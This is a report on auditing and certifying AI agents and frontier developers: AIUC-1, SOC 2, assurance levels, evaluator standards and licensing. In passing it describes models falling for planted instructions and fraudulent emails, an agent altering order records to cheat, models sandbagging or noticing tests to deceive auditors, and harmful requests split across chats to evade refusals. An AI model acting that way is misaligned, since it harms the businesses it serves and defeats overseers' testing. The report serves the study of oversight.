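AIUC-1 then requires adversarial tests every quarter and a review of the controls every year. Quarterly tests are an improvement for a product whose model may change several times a year. If a new model makes the refund agent pay five extra undeserved $100 refunds a day, and nobody notices until the next test, the shop could lose up to about $45,000 with quarterly tests and more than $180,000 with yearly ones.

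The tests help only if someone sees the results. *What to Make of AIUC-1* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest. A certificate issued in January will look the same in July even if the agent did badly in the spring retest, unless AIUC suspends it.

### What 900 or 2,000 tests can establish

Companies often publish the number of tests their agents went through. KPMG, the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certificate for an AI product, reports more than 900. The audit of UiPath, which sells office automation software, covered over 2,000 risk scenarios, according to stateofai.pages.dev. PowerToFly reports that the AI coding company Cursor went through "thousands of technical evaluations" in a dozen risk categories.

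UiPath's figure is more than twice KPMG's, but it covers three products. If the 2,000 scenarios were split evenly, each product had about 667. Splitting those evenly among a dozen risk categories, the number in Cursor's case, would leave 56 scenarios per category for each UiPath product. KPMG would have 75 per category if its 900 tests all concerned one product. By the same calculation as for the SOC 2 samples, a perfect score in one category would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.2% at UiPath and 3.9% at KPMG, so KPMG's smaller total could be the stronger evidence. The real split may be quite different, so a buyer should ask how many tests covered the failure that worries them.

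The calculation also assumes that the agent passed every test, which the number of tests doesn't show. An agent that fails 18 of 900 tests has passed 98% of them, whichever 18 it failed. If the 18 were clumsy answers to rude customers, most shops would still use it. If they were undeserved refunds in the 75 tests on fraud, the agent fell for 24% of the fraudulent emails, and a sensible shop wouldn't let it pay anyone without approval.

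So a buyer needs four facts that no count supplies:

- the pass mark, and whether AIUC or the seller set it
- the number of failures in each category, with their severity
- what the seller changed after a failure, and whether AIUC then used new tests or repeated the old ones
- the versions of the model, prompt and tools that took the final test

The certification process gives companies time to fix what the tests find, which is good for customers, but repeating the same tests can miss remaining weaknesses. Suppose the refund agent falls for 30 of 75 fraudulent emails, and the seller adds a filter that blocks those 30 by their wording. If AIUC sends the same 75 again, the agent will get a perfect score but may still fall for many others. Sending new emails of the same kinds would show whether the seller had fixed the weakness or only blocked the original emails.

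Companies tend to claim more in their announcements than any number of tests could support. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, said its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding client work. The evidence would support the narrower claim that the agents reached the required standard on AIUC's tests and that Schellman found the required controls in place. That claim is still valuable, since a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate usually establishes less about an agent's behaviour.

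### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

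Tests measure how an agent behaved on a given day, and the change records in a SOC 2 audit cover the months between tests. Together they could establish that an agent did well on a demanding set of tests and that nobody altered it afterwards without testing it again.

Suppose the seller's SOC 2 period runs from January to December, and AIUC tests the refund agent in the middle of March, June, September and December. On July 10 the model provider replaces the model. The June results are then for a model the agent no longer uses, and the September results are the first for the new one. The SOC 2 change records should contain the date of the switch, so a reader can calculate that shops relied on a model AIUC hadn't tested for about nine weeks. A control that forbade the switch until the agent had passed a new test would prevent this, and the accountant could check that the seller followed it.

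Combining SOC 2 with tests of the agent works only if both examinations cover the same agent and overlapping dates. A seller could have a SOC 2 report on its order dashboard and an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent. A buyer who saw both names on one badge might assume that each covered everything.

How much the tests reassure a buyer also depends a lot on what the accountant signs. If the buyer receives an ordinary SOC 2 opinion and a separate certificate from AIUC, no accountant has taken responsibility for the test results. If AIUC-1 adds criteria to the SOC 2 examination, as in SOC 2+, the accountant's opinion has to cover them. The accountant could use AIUC's tests as the work of a specialist, but would first have to judge whether AIUC was competent and objective. Peer reviewers could later examine that judgement. This arrangement would be slower and more expensive than a separate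 certificate, but the buyer could rely on it much more.

The AICPA has its own conflict of interest. It writes the criteria for SOC 2, and it is now a partner in a product that uses one company's AI standard. If a better standard for testing agents appears, the AICPA will have a commercial reason to be slow to recognise it.

### Can AIUC judge agents fairly?

For ISO 27001, different organisations write the standard, accredit the certifiers and issue the certificates. AIUC does all three for AIUC-1, and it also runs the tests and has an insurance business. arc42, a site about software quality, warns that AIUC-1 is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

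AIUC gains when more companies want its certificate, and they'll want it less if many applicants fail. TRUSTe had the same incentive with its privacy seals. AIUC also helps applicants close gaps, which gives it a second conflict of interest. If its staff suggest a filter for fraudulent emails and then test the filter, they have a reason to find that it worked. ISO 27001 certifiers are banned from consultancy to prevent this. The outside auditors offer some protection, but AIUC decides who may act as one.

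Several other participants have more than one role. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs contributed to the standard, holds a certificate under it, and in February 2026 became the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, according to fp-redesign-agentcertified.pages.dev, which promotes a competing certification. AIUC's early investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models run inside many companies' agents. None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted a result. In small new fields, the same people and companies often fill several roles, and people who build agents know where agents fail.

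AIUC also has advisers with reason to want a demanding test. Schellman reports that AIUC's consortium includes more than 60 security chiefs and other security leaders from large companies. Many of them work for businesses that buy agents and so gain nothing from an easy test.

The best defence of the arrangement is that an insurer loses money when the agents it covers fail. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), written after AIUC raised another $40 million, argues that pricing jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), hallucinations and data leaks into a premium disciplines companies faster than any framework document. AIUC may have to pay for the damage if it insures an agent that should have failed its tests, whereas TRUSTe paid nothing when one of its members filled people's inboxes with junk mail.

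The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay. In an invented example, AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying a seller that also buys $1 million of cover. Each year, a sound agent has a 1% chance of causing a loss of the full $1 million, and a weak agent has a 6% chance. If AIUC passes a weak agent as sound and charges the seller the premium for a sound one, expected claims rise by $50,000 a year (5% of $1 million). If AIUC pays the claims itself, the increase cancels out its whole fee. If other insurers carry 90% of the risk, as often happens when a young company arranges large policies, AIUC's share of the increase is only $5,000, so it gains $45,000 by passing the weak agent. When a seller takes the certificate without the insurance, AIUC no longer has this incentive.

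An insurer can also profitably cover a risky agent if the premium is high enough, so it doesn't need every agent to be safe. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a useful incentive to measure risk accurately, but the public sees only that an agent passed. If two refund agents both have the certificate and one seller pays four times as much for the same cover, the premiums are a far better guide to the agents' risk than the certificate. Neely suggests that executives ask who will underwrite an AI system and what the policy excludes. The shop's owner could also ask about the premium, although the seller may not want to answer.

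Finally, insurers care about the losses they have to pay for. If the policy has a $25,000 deductible, regular $90 refunds for lamps that weren't broken will never lead to a claim. An honest customer whom the agent wrongly refuses will probably shop elsewhere, which costs the insurer nothing. AIUC therefore has a stronger financial reason to look for failures that could empty a business's bank account in a weekend than for the small mistakes an ordinary shop is most likely to suffer.

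On the whole, the insurance link makes AIUC more credible than a certifier that earns only fees, but buyers can't tell how much more until AIUC discloses what share of claims it pays. It would also help to publish the proportion of applicants that fail, which should already be available, and the rate of serious incidents among certified agents, which will take years to collect.

### The refund agent with both kinds of evidence

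If the refund agent's seller had a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate for the same product, the shop's owner could check the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence from SOC 2 | Evidence from tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer who left in March can't open customer records | A sample of account removals | None needed |
| No single refund exceeds $100 | The code, a trial request for $101, and a year of change records | Attempts to talk the agent into larger or repeated refunds |
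| The agent resists fraudulent emails | Records that the seller tests each new model | The number of fraudulent emails that worked |
| The agent pays customers who are owed money and refuses the rest | Records of daily checks, if the seller includes processing integrity | Error rates on ordinary emails, in both directions |
| The agent won't alter an order record to settle a complaint | A permission setting that stops it from editing records | Complaints that the agent could settle by cheating |

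The tests add the most information about how the agent handles fraudulent emails, because AIUC-1 calls for adversarial testing and the outcome is easy to judge. For ordinary mistakes, the owner should find out whether the tests covered a return policy like the shop's. AIUC's reliability tests check for invented facts and unauthorized tool calls, but an agent can refund the wrong customer without making either error.

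Record-tampering is the hardest to test for. If the seller has given the agent permission to edit orders, falsely marking a lamp as returned isn't an unauthorized tool call, so a test for such calls won't necessarily catch it. AIUC would have to build situations where cheating was possible and useful, then check the order records. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because recent models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Removing the agent's permission to edit orders is easier and more certain to work.

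With a test result, the owner can at least estimate how much fraud would cost. Suppose three of 500 new fraudulent emails (0.6%) succeeded. A shop that receives 200 such emails a month would then expect to pay about one fraudulent refund, of at most $100. Allowing for chance in the test, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or three refunds a month. Most shops would accept that loss to avoid answering every complaint by hand.

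The estimate holds only while real fraudsters write emails like the ones in the test. Once one finds wording that works and keeps using it, the shop's loss depends on the daily limit in the refund tool's code and how quickly somebody reads the alert.

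## What would an audit of AI safety examine, and who could carry it out?

An audit of AI safety would examine what a model does, including under attack, and how its developer tests, protects and releases it. Outside groups have done parts of this work at a few leading developers. Governments, accountants and AI researchers have not agreed on who is qualified to do all of it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan so far. It proposes that outsiders with access to a developer's confidential information check the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The plan covers developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

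The plan wouldn't apply to the refund agent's seller, because the seller builds on another company's model, but it would probably apply to the model provider. The paper argues that an audit of a company like the seller can be fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. That is right for the claim that the agent resists fraudulent emails, but the model audit matters much less for the $100 cap if the refund tool's code enforces it.

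### Four kinds of risk

| Risk | Example at the refund agent's model provider | What existing certificates offer |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses the model to write thousands of fraudulent refund emails | ISO 42001 makes the provider consider foreseeable misuse, but the provider decides how much is acceptable |
| Unintended behaviour | The model alters an order record to settle a complaint | ISO 42001 requires tests but sets no pass mark |
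| Information security | A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover general protections, such as control of access |
| "Emergent social phenomena" | A user becomes emotionally dependent on the provider's chatbot | ISO 42001's impact assessment may cover it |

The paper compares these categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered everything except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that caused no very significant harm. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because slow harms, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI, seldom show up as single incidents. The plan excludes these harms by design.

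In each category, the auditor would check the developer's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Checking claims alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before a release could easily pass. But the paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. Until there are agreed criteria, an auditor may have little to judge a developer against except the developer's own policies, which is also the main weakness of ISO 42001.

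Brundage and colleagues would keep the existing security certificates. They describe SOC 2, ISO 27001 and penetration testing as mature and widely adopted, and say that many developers may have sound conventional security. Outsiders have done far less to assess security problems specific to AI, such as theft of model weights and inputs designed to fool a model. Under the plan, the lead auditor would read the results of the ordinary security audits and look for gaps between them and the AI-specific assessments. Data poisoning can fall into such a gap, because a security auditor may regard it as a question about the model and a model tester may regard it as a question about access to files.

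### Why audit the company as well as the model?

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it. A developer runs many models at once, including unreleased ones that its staff use with broader permissions than any customer has. An auditor who tests only the public product could find it well controlled and never learn about a riskier model in use inside the company.

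The same model can also become riskier when the developer gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some requests to a different model. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat might still carry it out if the request is split into harmless-looking pieces across several chats. Conversely, a developer can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe by limiting what it can access.

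Finally, a company may guard its public service well but its research computers poorly. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as the models. Records of hardware use can reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned. Governance covers who can stop a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff feel free to raise problems. Examining it also helps auditors decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a test report is less reliable if its author's bonus depended on releasing the model on time.

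### What auditors would need to see

Most outside evaluators today have roughly the same access as a paying customer. They send the model inputs and study its outputs, which researchers call black-box access. With gray-box access, they can also see some of what happens in between, such as the model's written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights and all the model's internal calculations. Auditors may also need material from outside the model, such as training data, source code, incident records and interviews with staff.

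They would also need versions of the model without its safety filters. If the refund agent's model provider says that a filter stops 99% of planted instructions, an auditor can switch the filter off and test how the model responds to the 1% that would get through. A customer can test the model only with the filter on.

Evaluators often work under poor conditions. They seldom have more than a few weeks, and sometimes have only days. Developers have changed models during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. They also often decline to promise not to train on the evaluator's questions. A model trained on them may answer them well without being any safer.

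Developers have good reason to be careful with access, because a leak could expose their secrets or help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential papers in a closed environment and takes no part in commercial decisions. Auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and the developer could split the most sensitive material among several people. These measures seem adequate for documents and interviews. White-box access is harder to arrange safely, because a single stolen copy of the weights would be enough to cause this harm.

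### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some reasoning, a few internal documents | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
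| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
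| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safety work is bad. A developer that advertises an "AAL-3 audit" without stating the conclusion tells buyers only how thorough the audit was.

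Suppose the refund agent's model provider claims that its model ignores 99% of planted instructions. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor sends the model a private set of such instructions and finds a similar rate. In AAL-2, the auditor also repeats the provider's own tests, asks whether the provider left out any bad results, and compares statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that sellers are using the audited model. In AAL-3, the auditor keeps monitoring the model, and the conclusion lapses if the model changes. AAL-4 would be for a buyer who suspects the provider of building a special, well-behaved model to show the auditors.

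For a shop, AAL-2 would be a big improvement on what is available now. The higher levels would add little, because a provider has no obvious reason to run an elaborate fraud over $90 refunds. Governments have much better reasons to want AAL-3 or AAL-4 if they are worried about a secret training run or about whether a rival country is keeping to an agreement.

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that AAL-1 is not thorough enough to count as an audit under some professions' standards. Cost is a weak objection to AAL-2 at the largest companies, given what Alphabet has paid for SOC audits, but it could be an obstacle for a small laboratory.

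### What auditors can't do yet

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The hardest problem is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can study every document the developer provides and still not know about one it held back. Models can be hidden too, since an employee can carry one out on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden models by accounting for how the company used its chips, but the records would have to be nearly complete. If a developer has 100,000 AI chips and can show what they were doing for 97% of the year, the other 3% is about 1.1 million chip-days. If its main model took 20,000 chips 90 days to train, or 1.8 million chip-days, the developer could have used the unexplained time to train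 another model with about 60% as much computing power.

Another difficulty is that auditors need to see the information that developers most want to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, may eventually help. A developer could use them to prove that it was still running the audited model while keeping the model secret, but they need too much computing power to use at scale on frontier models. In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to run tests that kept each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

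AI models may also deceive auditors without help from the company. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills could appear safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to need stronger methods against this within months or years. The July 2026 tests of Mythos 5 and the later dispute over whether newer models had noticed they were being tested suggest that auditors already need them.

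Some older remedies don't depend on new technology. Developers could let auditors work inside the company permanently, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, or someone could pay a bounty to employees who reveal hidden models. Both would be much easier to start than zero-knowledge proofs, though inspectors who work alongside the staff every day may become less sceptical over time.

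### AEF-1: rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, RAND and Transluce, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. It is a voluntary checklist for AI evaluators that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness. For instance, an evaluator's fee can't depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose any financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators also choose their own methods and measures, rather than simply confirming the developer's tests.

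An AEF-1 disclosure would include who did the evaluation, what they examined, what access they lacked, and whether the developer could restrict publication. A SOC 2 report also names the auditor and describes the tests, but the auditor does not have to say whether anyone tested the model freely. ISO 42001 certificates contain even less. If the refund agent's model provider quotes an outside test of how the model handles planted instructions, the disclosure would help a shop owner find out how long the tester had and whether the provider could have blocked publication of a bad result.

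AEF-1 can make a test more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the test broader. It sets no pass mark for models, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Large companies usually have internal auditors, employees or contractors who check the company's controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting this practice for AI developers. Internal auditors would check three levels: whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves, whether systems around the model detect misuse and protect its weights, and whether the people in charge of safety can actually stop a release.

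ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 already require internal audits, but only of the management system the certificate covers. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at frontier developers covered governance of the whole organisation or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports didn't provide that assurance. Existing reviews also largely left out staff use of unreleased models. An internal auditor could report to the board that, for example, engineers had used a new model for six weeks before anyone finished its safety tests.

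Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who examined models once a year would have checked only about one release in three. Governance changes more slowly, so a yearly review of it may be enough. Gomez and colleagues favour flexible audit teams, with a chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists for technical work.

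Shop owners would rarely see the results of an internal audit, because the reports normally go to the board. Brundage and colleagues also regard internal auditors as too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. An external auditor could still start from the internal auditors' record of known problems and ask what the company did about them.

### Testing whether staff understand what they built

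Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits" in October 2026. These resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it, who can't use AI during the meeting.

The team has to show that it thoroughly understands the design, how the work was done and what the code does, and that it has a good grasp of the findings. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody responsible understands each important aspect. The team doesn't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what researchers in general know. If the team fails, it has to stop that work and any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

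The paper cites some evidence that understanding is declining. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In randomized experiments, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were not significantly more efficient on average. This evidence doesn't prove that a leading developer has released a dangerous model because its staff didn't understand it, but it makes it plausible that an approval can become a formality.

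A SOC 2 auditor can find a ticket showing that an engineer approved a change, but a comprehension audit would show whether the engineer could explain it. Anthropic mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet. In a comprehension audit, an auditor could have asked the team how the environments were cut off and how anyone had checked, and the team might have discovered the mistake while preparing an answer.

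Checking a random sample of contributions, as in a SOC 2 audit, would probably reveal a widespread lack of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous contribution. Under the proposal, auditors could look for important contributions instead, which should improve the odds of finding a dangerous one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of protection:

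- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

This structure is sensible. It combines outside assessment with something close to the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues proposed, and it covers models during training, which many product certificates don't.

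But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which gives the companies being audited a large say in what auditors look for. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could set rules for auditors if it had the authority and staff.

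Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define a qualified assessor and has no test of independence or procedure for conflicts of interest. One developer could bring in a team of experienced attackers for six months, another could hire a consultancy for a week to review controls that the same consultancy had designed, and both could say they had kept the promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. Her criticism of the accord is fair, although she runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and stricter qualifications could keep out some of its competitors.

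### Accountants or AI specialists?

Accountants already have rules about independence, and other accountants inspect their work. They are used to handling confidential records and signing conclusions that a client dislikes. AI evaluators may be just as honest, but they usually have no professional body that can review their work afterwards and punish bad work.

The rules sometimes fail, as the template reports in the SOC 2 market showed. Arthur Andersen earned about $27 million from consulting for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and $25 million from auditing it. American law later restricted the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues add that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, which auditors at the higher assurance levels would have to do.

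Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers fool them. They can write new planted instructions when the old ones fail, or notice that a model's reasoning mentions being in a test. Good records don't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. An accountant might check that all 500 test emails had a recorded result and miss that the model had recognised them as tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should.

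The evaluators' weakness is that they depend on the companies they examine. If they write a critical report, they may lose access to the next model. Many experts also own shares in AI developers, often from earlier jobs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and let recent employees help only with narrow technical tasks.

Even a well-run evaluator could have trouble meeting accountants' usual standards for independence. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten its independence. An evaluator that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each client. It would need at least ten equal clients to bring that share down to 10%. One suggestion is that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that evaluators could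 take on other work. It would be better to change who pays the auditor. The money could come from a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers, though there is little evidence yet about which would work best.

Advocates for both professions have something to gain. The AICPA now has a joint offering with AIUC, and Desai's firm carries out AIUC-1 audits. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could get work from the audits the paper proposes. These interests don't make either case wrong, and Desai and Brundage's group agree that audits need both kinds of expertise.

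Accountants and evaluators could divide the work, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. Accountants could check the release records, the conflicts of interest and whether the company fixed what it promised to fix, while evaluators tested the model by attacking it. Whoever can judge the most important claim should probably lead. If that claim is that the model resists planted instructions, an evaluator who keeps untidy records is a safer choice than an accountant who can't tell a hard attack from an easy one.

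### Should governments license the auditors?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private verifiers. Developers would have to use one of these verifiers to show that they comply with the rules. The government wouldn't need to employ enough experts to inspect every model, and it could withdraw the licence of a verifier that did poor work.

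The arrangement works only if the government can recognise poor work. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, some will look for the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues describe how America's aviation regulator delegated too much to Boeing. By the time of the 737 MAX, the company was certifying 96% of the parts itself, and in an internal survey 39% of the employees who represented the regulator reported "undue pressure". Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Licensed verifiers would at least work for a separate company, but a regulator without its own experts could still approve whatever they sent.

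Brundage and colleagues therefore want an organisation to audit the auditors. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, repeat some of the auditors' work and remove the accreditation of those who failed. It would be a private nonprofit so that it could pay its staff more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

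American law does not yet go this far. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. On the same day, OpenAI published its own federal plan, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's September overview covers proposals from states, Congress, the White House and industry.

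Brundage and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier AI, fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. They found few substantive safety standards in existing regulation, which mostly requires developers to have some policy. A licensed auditor would therefore have few legal standards to check developers against. Some proposals would also protect audited developers from lawsuits, which would give developers even more reason to choose lenient auditors.

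Britain has chosen to build up the profession before regulating it. In September 2025 its government published a *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which plans a voluntary code of ethics drafted by a group of experts, a framework for the skills assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new methods. Professional certification could follow. This is slower than licensing, and in the meantime any British firm can call itself an AI auditor, but it would avoid licensing people whose skills nobody yet knows how to test.

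### How much of this has happened?

According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first outside assessments at AAL-1 was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results and safeguards. It has also read an unredacted safety document, so it could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. A SOC 2 auditor wouldn't normally give an opinion on the risk of sabotage or the redactions.

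Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. OpenAI let outsiders criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss before it published the model's weights. In October 2026, METR, an outside organisation, carried out an assessment at OpenAI with deep access to the company's internal systems.

Evaluators can use AEF-1 now, but licensing, comprehension audits as a condition of release, and the two highest assurance levels are still proposals. The accord includes a promise of outside audits, but each company can interpret that promise for itself.

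A shortage of people need not hold up audits at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and an auditor costs $200,000 a year, each audit takes about five person-years. One audit for each of the accord's six signatories would take 30 person-years, or a tenth of the annual capacity of 300 people. Auditing every major release, at one release every 110 days, would take about a third of that capacity, which would be a heavy but possible load for people who also have research to do.

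## Should a security certificate be required before an AI safety claim is accepted?

A buyer has good reason to want evidence of security before relying on a safety claim, because a test result is unreliable if somebody can alter the agent afterwards. A general security certificate is only partial evidence that the agent is protected from such changes. Requiring one would probably exclude a few unsafe sellers, along with some safe ones that can't afford it, and the buyer would learn almost nothing about the sellers that qualified.

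### Who makes a certificate a condition?

The clearest rule comes from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, mostly in health care. It certifies the security of an AI system already in use only if the seller also earns the underlying general security certificate, which can be an e1, i1 or r2 (HITRUST, 2024). A seller that meets the AI requirements but fails the general assessment gets a report on its AI security and no certificate. If the seller later loses its r2 certificate, it loses the AI one too. HITRUST also requires an average score of 83 or 62, depending on the assessment, but the score measures the maturity of the seller's controls, not how often its agent misbehaves.

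The Cloud Security Alliance has a similar condition for Level 2 of its STAR for AI programme. Companies reach Level 2 by extending an ISO 27001 certificate, an ISO 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, according to the alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. A company can therefore reach Level 2 without ISO 42001. For the ISO routes, the alliance's *Submission Guide STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) requires the company's auditor to submit the certificate.

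The Cloud Security Alliance's instructions to auditors are less strict. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) apply to companies like the refund agent's seller. The auditor should obtain reports such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 and "Check if AI-specific risks were part of the scope". Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply to companies that train models. Here the auditor should obtain such reports only "if available", and confirm that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Both kinds of company need an independent assessment every year, but no particular certificate.

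Governments require certificates more often, usually with an exception. American law, as quoted by FedRAMP, directs the White House budget office to issue guidance that "includes requirements for agencies to obtain a FedRAMP authorization" for the cloud services it covers. But under the budget office's memorandum, which FedRAMP published, an agency can demand the authorization before awarding a contract only if an "adequate number of vendors" would remain to compete for it, or if the law exempts the contract from competition. The memorandum also allows temporary authorizations of up to twelve months so that agencies can try new services.

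Since 2014, Britain has required suppliers bidding for certain public contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate or "demonstrate that equivalent controls are in place", according to the UK government's *PPN 014 Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025). The government's *PPN 014 (PA 2023)* says buyers should, where necessary, exclude a supplier that can't get a satisfactory certification before the award. An older government note on G-Cloud, its catalogue of cloud services, encouraged suppliers to mention the certificate, "but it is not a requirement".

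The Pentagon is moving towards security requirements written for AI. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) reports that the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and to CMMC, its certification programme for contractors' cybersecurity.

A contract can also set rules for a model's behavior without requiring a security certificate. In June 2026 the General Services Administration revised a draft clause for language models that process government data. The models should be "truthful" and "acknowledge uncertainty" where necessary, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm's summary also covers data rights and a preference for American models, but mentions no security certificate.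 Contractors wouldn't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, so an agency that doubted a model's truthfulness would mostly have to test it without access to its code or weights.

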